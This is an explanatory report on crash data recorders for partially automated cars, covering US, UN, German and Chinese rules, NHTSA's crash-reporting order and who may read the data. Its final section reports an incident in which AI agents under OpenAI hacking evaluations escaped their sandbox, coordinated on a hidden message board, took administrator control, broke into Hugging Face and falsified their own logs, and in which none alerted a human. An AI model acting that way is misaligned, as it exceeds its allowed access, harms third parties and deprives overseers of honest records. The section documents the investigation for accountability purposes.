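
### The US rule on crash recorders

The 2006 federal rule on event data recorders, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies only if a carmaker chooses to fit a recorder. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the rule that later lengthened the recording window. Vehicles that weigh more than 5,500 pounds empty are exempt, and one member of the public told NHTSA that this exempts some heavy electric cars.

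The rule's text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists 15 items that every recorder must save. For the seconds before a crash, these are the car's speed, how far the driver is pressing the accelerator, and whether the brake is on. The rest include the change in speed during the impact, the driver's seat-belt status, when the front airbags fired, and whether the recorder finished saving. Steering angle, anti-lock braking and stability control are optional, but a recorder that saves them must use the rule's format. The rule's definition of crash data excludes audio and video. Neither the required nor the optional items include anything about automation.

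Under the rule, the recorder triggers when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires. That rate of change is about 1.5 g. The NTSB assumed that a car like the Mach-E can brake at about 1 g on a dry road, so even an emergency stop would not trigger the recorder.

Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car enough to trigger a recording. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister institute suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger one. NHTSA replied that the suggestion was outside the scope of its rulemaking.

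FindLaw's *Crash test performance and survivability* requires the saved data to survive federal crash tests and stay retrievable for at least ten days. Accelerator, brake and engine-speed data are exempt, probably because no one operates the pedals in a crash test. Ten days is short, given that Ford took 13 days to learn of the San Antonio crash. In practice the data usually last much longer, because the memory holds them without power and the recorder must lock the record of any crash in which an airbag deployed.

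Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of a model's first sale. This helps explain why police could read the airbag modules of both Fords themselves. But under the wording in FindLaw's *Data retrieval tools*, the duty covers only the data that Part 563 requires, so Ford did not have to offer a tool for its BlueCruise or driver-monitoring modules.

### From 5 seconds to 20

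Part 563 originally required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. NHTSA had first proposed eight seconds but chose five, partly because it worried about overloading the recorder's processor. In 2015 Congress told the agency to find out how many seconds of data investigators needed.

NHTSA hired researchers at Virginia Tech, who found that five-second recordings from existing crash records missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. The researchers then used recordings of everyday driving from two earlier studies to measure how long the relevant actions took. To capture 90% of cases, a recorder would need to save 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes, 6 seconds for road departures, and 16 to 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on the number of lanes.

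NHTSA chose 20 seconds mainly because of the intersection findings. That is reasonable for the question Congress asked, but the researchers measured how long drivers take to approach an intersection or recover from a drift. Those times are a poor guide to how long someone supervising automation may have been looking away. The San Antonio driver's inattention began at least 34 seconds before the crash.

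The 2024 amendment also raised the recording rate from two readings a second to ten, because a driver can press and release the brake within half a second. Each item now requires 201 readings instead of 11.

Carmakers objected to the cost. NHTSA estimated that the seven items affected would need an extra 1.33 kilobytes of memory per crash, at a cost of $0.87 to $2.20 a car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, estimated $5.40 a car, plus an average of $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. General Motors said its newest recorder saved 46 items from before a crash, and recording them all at the new length and rate would take about 11 times the memory. NHTSA answered that the new length and rate applied only to the seven items in its own lists.

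Some carmakers also doubted the benefit of longer recordings. GM already recorded eight seconds and considered that more than enough. SAE's recorder committee expected the extra seconds to show mostly steady driving, and asked NHTSA to weigh their value against drivers' privacy.

Backup power was another complaint. A crash can cut off the car's battery, so the recorder relies on capacitors, which store just enough energy to finish saving the data. More data takes longer to save and may need larger capacitors. Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio crash was empty because it suddenly lost power. Part 563 did not require that module to have backup power.

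NHTSA originally set a deadline of September 2027. It found no compelling reason to phase the change in, and it said it did not share the worry that carmakers would disable their recorders to avoid the rule. In May 2026 it changed its mind on both points. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) applies the new window to 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and to all of them from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. The agency estimated the savings at $35.5 million to $89.8 million and cited the risk that carmakers would disable recorders, which the trade group had raised again in its petition. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for writing the rule.

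The longer window could reduce the automation data that vehicles record. In its comments on the proposal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that some manufacturers might stop recording the status of driver-assistance systems to free up memory. NHTSA itself suggested that manufacturers short of memory could reallocate it from items that Part 563 does not require. In both Ford crashes, those voluntary items included separate fields for whether emergency braking was enabled and whether the car had requested it. A carmaker could comply with the amended rule by dropping these fields to make room for 15 more seconds of speed and pedal readings.

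### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB first asked for automation data in 2017, after the Williston crash. It made three recommendations:

- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash involving automation, including who or what was in control and how often and how long each acted.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that list as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to see that its own staff and the NTSB could readily get the data.
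- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and to make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on.

By 2020 neither agency had done enough to satisfy the board, which marked all three "Open—Unacceptable Response". When NHTSA proposed the 20-second window in 2022, the NTSB urged it to add automation data. Insurers and safety groups also wanted more data on driver assistance. NHTSA agreed that additional data might help reconstruct crashes, but said that Congress had asked only about recording time. The agency said it might address other data in a later rule.

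The government's list of planned rules in fall 2024 included a first step toward adding data on partial automation to Part 563, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB doesn't explain why in its report on the two Ford crashes. It called the lack of action "alarming" and closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded", though it acknowledged that NHTSA's crash-reporting order had achieved some of what the NTSB wanted.

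In their place, the board asked NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that every new car capable of Level 2 records at least four kinds of data. Its letter to the agency lists system availability, "engagement and activation denial", driver alerts, and system faults (NTSB, 2026). Activation denial means the system blocked the driver's attempt to turn it on. The faults include those in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, and lane centering.

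This is more specific than the 2017 wording. Part 563's rule on commercial tools would also cover the new data, so police could find out whether BlueCruise was on without calling Ford. But the new list omits what the car's sensors detected, although the NTSB complained at length about missing detection data in San Antonio. It also doesn't distinguish between a warning that the system requested and one that the driver received. The phrase "at a minimum" leaves room for NHTSA to add both.

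The NTSB sent the letter on April 14, 2026, and asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA had already said it would review the recommendations. The rule NHTSA issued in May changed the timetable for the 20-second window but not the list of data.

### The UN's two recorders

Many countries outside the United States base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations. Regulation 160 covers crash recorders, and Regulation 157 requires a separate log of whether a person or the automated system was driving.

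EU law has required crash recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. By NHTSA's count, Regulation 160 has 23 mandatory items for the period before a crash, including the status of emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering. The NTSB pointed out that these fields would in effect capture partial automation, which the regulation does not name, because a Level 2 system is adaptive cruise control and lane steering working together.

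The European rules appear to require recorders to cover the 5 seconds before a crash, not 30 as the NTSB wrote. The EU regulation that the board cites, 2019/2144, requires data from shortly before a collision but does not specify a number of seconds. Regulation 160, which contains the technical requirements, sets the period at 5 seconds. SAE's committee also told NHTSA that the European rule, like those of China, Japan, South Korea and Russia, requires at least 5 seconds of data at two readings a second. The NTSB is still right that Europe requires data on driver assistance and the United States does not, but the amended US rule will require a much longer pre-crash recording than Europe's.

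Regulation 157 has been in force since 2021 and covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, Level 3 features that drive on motorways and similar roads. A car with one must have a *Data Storage System for Automated Driving* (DSSAD). Instead of measurements around an impact, it stores a timestamped entry whenever one of these events occurs:

- The system switches on or off. If the driver ended it, the entry shows whether they used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator.
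- The system asks the driver to take over. The entry gives the reason, such as a planned exit, an unexpected event, a driver who is unresponsive or out of the seat, or a failure.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency maneuver starts or ends.
- The system begins a minimum-risk maneuver, such as stopping because nobody has taken over.
- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
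- The car detects a collision, or the crash recorder receives its trigger.

Each entry carries the date and time, accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. If several events share a timestamp, the log must preserve their order. Manufacturers must document the log's capacity. The regulation gives 2,500 entries as a guide, or about six months of use. When the log is full, new entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a severe crash and remain readable through a standard interface even if the car loses main power. The regulation also requires adequate protection against manipulation, including erasure, but does not prescribe a method.

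Such a log would have settled some of the disputes about earlier crashes. In Katy, Texas, it would have shown the driver overriding the system with the accelerator. In Key Largo, Autopilot shut itself off with no recorded reason, whereas a DSSAD must record why a system hands over control. Neither car was required to have one, because Regulation 157 does not apply to Level 2. A DSSAD would have been little help in Tempe, where the decisive changes were in how the software classified what it detected and came tenths of a second apart.

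### National rules and a possible global one

Germany required a log of this kind before the UN did. Since 2017, section 63a of its Road Traffic Act has required cars at Level 3 and above to store the position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. The data are normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car was in a crash.

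The German rules for driverless vehicles, added in 2021 as section 1g, are broader. The vehicle's keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including speed, position, the status of safety systems, the delay on the network connection, and commands sent from outside. Events that require a record include crashes, near-crashes, unplanned swerves and interventions by the remote supervisor, so a record can be required even when nothing hits the car. The wrong answer that a remote agent sent to a Waymo taxi in Austin would probably count as information sent from outside.

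China has a mandatory standard for ordinary crash recorders, GB 39732-2020. A second standard, GB 44497-2024, began to apply in January 2026 to new vehicle types at Level 3 and above. It combines the two UN approaches by requiring both timestamped entries for events such as takeover requests and continuous data from around the time of a collision or a serious risk of one.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers decide through regulations what data companies must collect and share as a condition of putting a self-driving car on the road. The Act itself doesn't list the data, so nobody can compare the British requirements with the others until those regulations exist.

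The United States has no equivalent of the DSSAD. A study group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE's DSSAD standard, which also prevents anyone from copying or deleting crash data through the car's diagnostic port. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying this would need a separate rulemaking. The agency was then helping to draft a UN global regulation on automated driving that might require a DSSAD. If the United States votes for such a regulation, it must begin considering the requirements at home, but it does not have to adopt them.

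| Rule | Trigger | Window | Automation fields | Tamper protection | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563 (US) | Speed change of 8 km/h in 150 ms, or airbag firing | 5 s before; 20 s for all large makers' cars from September 2031 | None | None, beyond locking airbag events against overwriting | Anyone with the commercial tool and a legal right to the data |
| Part 563 with the NTSB's proposal | Same | Same | Availability, engagement, refused activation, alerts, faults | Same | Same |
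| UN Regulation 160, as applied in the EU | Similar speed change, or restraint firing | 5 s before | Status of emergency braking, cruise control, lane steering | Required | National authorities, for crash research |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Each listed event | About 2,500 entries | Who was in control, handovers, overrides, failures | Required, method left open | Depends on national law; standard interface |
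| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a (Level 3 and up) | Change of control, takeover request, malfunction | Six months; three years after a crash | The same events, with time and position | Left to further regulations | Authorities; people with a claim after a crash |

### San Antonio under each rule

The San Antonio airbag module did not show whether BlueCruise was on, and no recorder showed whether the car had detected the Honda, issued a collision warning or had its speed-limiting cruise control on. Only telematics showed the two distraction alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact.

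Part 563 as it stands would have added no data, since Ford's module already exceeded its requirements. The 20-second version would have shown the car holding a nearly constant speed for longer with nobody touching the pedals. An investigator could infer from this that some form of cruise control was on, but not that the car was steering itself.

Under the NTSB's proposal, investigators could have answered the question about BlueCruise from the airbag module alone. The module would also have recorded alerts, which presumably include collision warnings. The proposal does not set a recording window, so the number of distraction alerts captured would depend on the length chosen. A five-second window would have missed both alerts, and a 20-second window would have captured only the later one.

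A recorder built to Regulation 160 would also have recorded the status of the car's lane steering, which shows whether the car was steering itself. The 5-second European window would have missed both alerts, though a 30-second window would have covered them.

Regulation 157 and section 63a would not have applied to a Level 2 car. If Ford had fitted a DSSAD anyway, it would have recorded the time of every switch between manual driving and BlueCruise on that trip, so investigators would not have had to rely on telematics for those times. It would not have recorded where the driver was looking.

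Neither the US rule, the NTSB's proposal nor the two UN regulations would have required the car to record whether it had detected the Honda. Ford had voluntarily designed the BlueCruise module to save that information, and no rule required the module to work.

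## Who is told of a crash and who may read the data

Recorded data is useful only if someone learns of the crash and can read the data. Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but only once they know about them, and Ford learned of its fatal crash in San Antonio from an online forum. The rules on who may read the data are even less settled. A federal law determines who owns the few seconds of data in a car's event data recorder, but it does not cover camera images or, probably, the data on a manufacturer's servers.

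### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in 2026. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires these companies to report a crash on a public road if driving automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to a hospital for treatment, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle striking a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

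The 30-second rule also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. Without a margin, a company could leave out any crash in which the software disengaged just before impact, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked NHTSA to cut the margin to five seconds, which would still cover Key Largo. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. The choice depends largely on how many crashes a 30-second margin covers that a five-second one would miss, but neither organization gave figures.

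The Alliance took its five-second figure from UN Regulation 171, under which manufacturers notify European authorities of safety-critical events. That regulation covers Level 2 systems, but the Alliance also wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force when the two Fords crashed. The current version replaced it on June 16, 2025, and relaxed several deadlines, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The deadlines all run from the day the company learns of the crash.

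| Crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user struck | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Level 2, airbag deployment only | Five days | Five days |
| Level 2, tow-away only | Five days | No report |
| ADS, property damage only | Monthly, with no damage threshold | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved; five days after a tow-away or airbag deployment |

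The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes states that Level 2 tow-away crashes are still reportable. But the order itself limits the tow-away criterion to ADS vehicles, and Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized NHTSA for the change.

The end of the compulsory ten-day update has received less attention. A company must now update a serious report only if it receives important new information, and the update is due by the 15th of the following month. The company has no duty to look for such information. Cruise's false reporting shows that a compulsory update can fail too, but the old rule at least made someone ask colleagues whether anything had changed.

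The order also requires reports only when there is a physical impact, though the impact need not involve the automated car. The Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not require reports of those incidents. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026).

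That document was part of a routine renewal. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies, and in May 2026 it asked for another three years. It had received 14 comments, many proposing changes, but left the order unchanged. The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA also plans to turn it into a regulation, which would make the reporting duty more permanent.

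NHTSA estimated that each report would take two hours of work, or 19,208 hours a year in all. In its comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that most of the work lies in checking crashes that turn out not to be reportable. It said manufacturers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA under a separate program between 2018 and 2022. Ford's experience supports the Alliance's point. The company told the NTSB that only 8% to 14% of the incidents it hears about are potentially relevant to the order. NHTSA did not change its estimate.

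### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. They include the make and model of the car, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency removes personal information, including the exact date and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

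Companies may ask NHTSA to treat three fields in a crash report as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account. They must mark the words in the account that they want withheld. NHTSA keeps properly claimed material out of the public files until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

These are the fields a reader most needs to work out why a crash happened. Without them, the public can learn that a certain model hit a parked car at night, but not which software was driving or what it did. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted that some technical details are trade secrets but argued that an account of a crash on a public road should rarely count as one. State transport departments have no better access. NHTSA told them that federal law bars it from sharing the confidential fields with third parties, including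 state governments.

NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of the reports. It wants early notice, even of unconfirmed allegations, and said that checking each one first would delay reports. It can investigate afterwards, and a company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. This is reasonable for an early-warning system, but it means researchers have to work from companies' own descriptions.

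### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. One other carmaker reported 99 and another 60. Eight reported between 10 and 31, and nine reported fewer than 10.

These figures partly measure how well each company detects crashes, so they don't show that Tesla's system is far less safe than everyone else's. Telematics alerted Tesla to 83% of the crashes it reported. A company whose cars send no such signal has to wait for a customer, lawyer or journalist to get in touch, and even then may not learn that the automation was on.

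The NTSB thinks crashes of cars not made by Tesla are probably underreported. More than half of model-year 2023 cars from nine other large manufacturers had the lane centering needed for Level 2, so it is hard to believe that they had so few reportable crashes.

Telematics doesn't explain the whole gap. The NTSB's percentages imply that about 745 reports came from other sources and that Tesla filed roughly 415 of those, still more than half. Tesla drivers may use the system more, or news coverage may make them more likely to mention it after a crash. Tesla's system may also crash more often. Readers can't tell from the database which of these explanations is right, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel with automation on.

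NHTSA has declined to add mileage to the order, saying the order is meant to flag possible defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. The Alliance correctly complains that the data lacks context and can't support valid comparisons, but it did not recommend adding mileage.

Even the number of Level 2 crash reports is uncertain. NHTSA expects about 3,704 a year and says this matches what it has received under the revised order. The NTSB's figures imply fewer than 2,900 over four and a half years. Neither agency explains the difference. Reports may have risen steeply, or the agencies may count them differently.

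### How Ford found out

Ford staff learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on a forum they monitored. They learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company because police had been unable to get information about the system. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA. The rule at the time gave Ford one day to report a fatal crash, counted from when it learned of the crash.

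Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports through December 2025, and none clearly shows its telematics detecting a customer's crash. Ford learned of 16 of the crashes from the driver or the driver's representative, and for 11 the database does not show how it found out. Telematics is listed as the source for two. One involved a pickup on which Ford was testing experimental automation, and the driver reported the other, according to the report's description.

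In the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency-call feature, 911 Assist, called 911 through the driver's phone and sent crash data to Ford. That data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. A separate telematics program had logged BlueCruise activity on the same trip but did not record crashes. Ford therefore had both records, but apparently nobody connected them. In San Antonio, 911 Assist made no call, probably because the driver had never enabled it.

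Ford normally removes identities from its telematics data, though it can link records to a particular car for an investigation. Removing identities protects drivers' privacy but makes it less likely that anyone will notice a particular car has crashed.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every new car capable of Level 2 automation to automatically notify its manufacturer of crashes that meet the order's criteria. The technology is already common. Europe has required automatic emergency calls in new models since 2018, and 16 carmakers offered free crash notification on at least some 2024 models in the United States. Carmakers would mainly need to add a field showing whether automation had recently been on. Tesla's reports are good evidence that automatic notification finds crashes that other channels miss.

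The recommendation does not say what happens when an owner has opted out of sharing data, as Ford allows, and it still depends on the manufacturer to pass the information on. Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to receive crash data from its vehicles should have a duty to identify and report the crashes. That change would not have to wait for new cars. NHTSA kept its existing definition, under which a company must act on information from any source but does not have to build a way to receive it.

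### Who owns the record

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court's authorization to read it. The Act makes exceptions for NTSB and NHTSA investigations, emergency medical response and traffic safety research, with limits on disclosing who was involved.

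The act uses the definition of a recorder from Part 563, which excludes audio and video, so it does not cover the six road images from the Philadelphia Ford or the photograph of its driver. It probably doesn't cover telematics on a company's servers either, because it refers to data that the recorder retains. For that kind of data, the contract between the driver and the manufacturer matters more. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data before they first activate BlueCruise, although they can withdraw their consent later and keep using the system.

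Owners have good reason to want more control over their data. A location reading every second shows where someone lives, worships and sees a doctor, and data collected for one purpose is easy to use for another. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and behavior without proper consent, including to companies that supply data to insurers. Cabin video is even more intrusive. Three days after the Tempe crash, police released footage of the Uber operator's face in the moments before the impact.

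Federal law already lets the NTSB use voice and video recordings from inside a vehicle but prohibits it from publishing them. The NTSB can still release relevant parts of a transcript or a written description. The restriction applies to the NTSB but not to local police.

Owners' control of crash data is a problem when the owner is also the person under suspicion. The victim may have been in another car or on foot, and have no ownership rights over the evidence. Dillon Angulo did not own the Key Largo snapshot, so he had to sue to get it. German law, by contrast, gives people with a claim after a crash a way to get the log of who was in control.

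Insurers also want access, both to set prices and to handle claims. Under a 2018 British law, an insurer must compensate victims when an insured car that was driving itself causes a crash, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. To apply that rule, the insurer needs to know whether the car was driving itself. This argument supports access to a few facts about a particular crash, but not to a continuous record of how a customer drives.

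### Trade secrets and misreadings

Manufacturers fear that detailed records would help competitors. A version number beside every crash might let a rival judge which software releases worked. That is a plausible commercial harm, but the same comparison would let the public see whether an update had fixed a problem. Ford itself cited BlueCruise version numbers to support its case after the NTSB's report.

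They also worry that outsiders will misread raw data. Without Ford's explanation, a lawyer or journalist could have given a false account of the Philadelphia crash by relying on the entry "moving" for the vehicle ahead, which was only a default value. But that explanation fits in a sentence, so the risk of misreading is a better reason to publish definitions of the fields than to withhold the data.

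Investigators and police, by contrast, complain that they can't read the data. Legal authority to obtain a module does little for them if only Ford or its supplier has the tools to extract the data. A rule requiring that tools for reading automation data be commercially available would remove that obstacle without weakening privacy, because police would still need the owner's consent or a court's authorization.

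### The break between the NTSB and Tesla

Control over data also lets a company give its account first. On March 30, 2018, a week after the Mountain View crash, Tesla published a blog post based on the car's logs. The company wrote that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the collision. The NTSB objected to the release. Tesla later told reporters that the crash could have happened only if the driver had not been paying attention.

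On April 12 the board announced that it had removed Tesla as a party to the investigation. Parties agree not to release investigative information before the board has checked it, and the board said that incomplete releases encourage wrong assumptions about the cause. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw so that it could correct misleading claims about Autopilot, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety.

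The later findings support the board's objection. Tesla's post left out how long before the crash the warnings came, how often the car detected the driver's hands in the last minute, and that Autopilot had steered toward the barrier. Its statements about the warnings and the final six seconds were accurate but gave a one-sided picture, and nobody outside the investigation had the log needed to correct it.

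Tesla still had a reasonable complaint about timing, because the board took almost two years to determine a probable cause and a company may face public accusations throughout that period. Releasing a fuller set of data early, after the board had checked it, would have answered both objections better than silence or a company blog post.

The removal ended Tesla's formal role in the investigation, but the board could still demand the car's data.

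### When the record belongs to someone else

The board's power to demand evidence has practical limits. The NTSB sent Google subpoena requests for the records for the San Antonio driver's second phone, but Google had not provided them when the board published its report two years after the crash. The report does not give Google's reason or indicate whether the board asked a court to enforce the subpoenas.

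The missing records probably would not have changed the account of the last five seconds, which the driver-monitoring module covered. They might have helped show what the driver was looking at before the two earlier alerts.

In Tempe, by contrast, police got the operator's records from the streaming services. Police investigating a possible crime can also seek a search warrant. An agency that investigates only for safety has to rely on subpoenas and cooperation, and a company with no connection to the car has little to gain by helping quickly.

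### Proposed settlements

The European Union's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It lets people who own, rent or lease a connected product, including a car, obtain the data it generates and have the company send it to someone they choose, such as a repairer or an insurer. The company can demand safeguards for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data. The act covers raw and lightly processed data but not conclusions that the company derives from it. A driver in Europe in the same position as the San Antonio driver could probably ask for his speed, but might not get the software's classification of him as attentive. The act doesn't give a pedestrian any claim on the data from the car that hit them. There is little evidence on crash cases so far because the act is so recent.

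Britain has chosen to rely on independent investigators. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can enter premises and demand information about incidents involving authorized self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Britain has long had similar bodies for air, sea and rail accidents. The government has been aiming to bring the whole system into force in late 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet. The closest evidence of how they might perform is the NTSB's work, which suggests that independence helps investigators reject a company's account but does not let them decrypt a module. The British scheme would not cover crashes like those involving Ford's BlueCruise, which is not a self-driving system.

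Aviation offers a model for sharing data across companies. US airlines contribute flight data and staff safety reports to a program the Federal Aviation Administration set up in 2007. A nonprofit, MITRE, holds the data and removes identifying details, and the airlines take part on the understanding that regulators will not use it to punish them. US airline deaths have fallen greatly since the 1990s, but better equipment and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much sharing helped.

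Carmakers already have a protected pool of this kind, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety. The NTSB used the partnership's lane-centering figures to show how many cars have Level 2, and also cites its research on the benefits of emergency braking. This is decent evidence that competitors will share data to answer questions about a whole fleet. But Tesla, which files most of the Level 2 crash reports, was not in the lane-centering study. A pool with identities removed is also unsuitable for a family or police force that wants to know about one car.

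The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would accept a single national repository run by NHTSA, as long as states and cities could not require separate reports. A single format would spare companies duplicate work and make records easier to compare. But if NHTSA also dropped Level 2 reporting, as the Alliance wants, the repository would leave out both fatal Ford crashes.

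## What records AI agent incidents have left so far

The fullest public record of an AI agent incident concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each published an account. Investigators ran into problems that also occur in car crash investigations, such as missing timestamps and a company that controlled what outsiders could read. Some of the agents had also falsified entries in their own records, a problem that crash investigators have not faced.

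### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used the log to work out the timeline, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity was a decoy. It recognized that an autonomous agent system was involved but did not know which model the system used.

Some of this evidence survived by luck, since a more careful intruder might have deleted the logs it came from. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts a later timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face reconstructed those actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

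Hugging Face first tried to read the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The outside researchers later ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which had to give them a version of its model without the filters.

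### The warnings OpenAI had

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI received a security alert on June 27, weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using a shared software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7.

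Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own inquiry had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could identify the intruder only by comparing their records.

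OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. Still, the estimate suggests that useful evidence existed and nobody was reading it, because OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on internal coding work rather than research.

Hugging Face published details faster than OpenAI. By July 29, it had released a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to an earlier blog post (Fortune, 2026).

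### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let in two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's actions, their results and the agent's unedited reasoning text.

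METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking safeguards switched off. Agents often wrote in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did.

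The first batches of transcripts gave an incomplete picture of the incident. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check coverage, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated this test on a larger sample and estimated that its selection covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With these, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a particular agent.

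METR could run this test because the board and the transcripts separately recorded the same events. The NTSB had similarly checked Ford's decoded data against the airbag module. But OpenAI supplied both of METR's sources, and it copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out.

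Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because an agent's environment sometimes reset to an earlier state and erased the latest part of the record. METR estimated the loss from resets at 3% to 4%. Messages on the board survived the resets, and one agent mentioned in its reasoning text that it had found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them by finding moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and assuming the actions in between were evenly spaced. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to check the estimates, which were mostly accurate, but METR still could not be sure which agents had been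 first to falsify an entry.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (fragments of text) long, so the researchers could read only small parts themselves. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious code change an innocent label, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught any.

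OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and added one of its seven questions. The inquiry did not cover the safeguards, the training behind the agents' behavior or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotes from the reasoning text to 30 passages. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that, while drafting, it was aware the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

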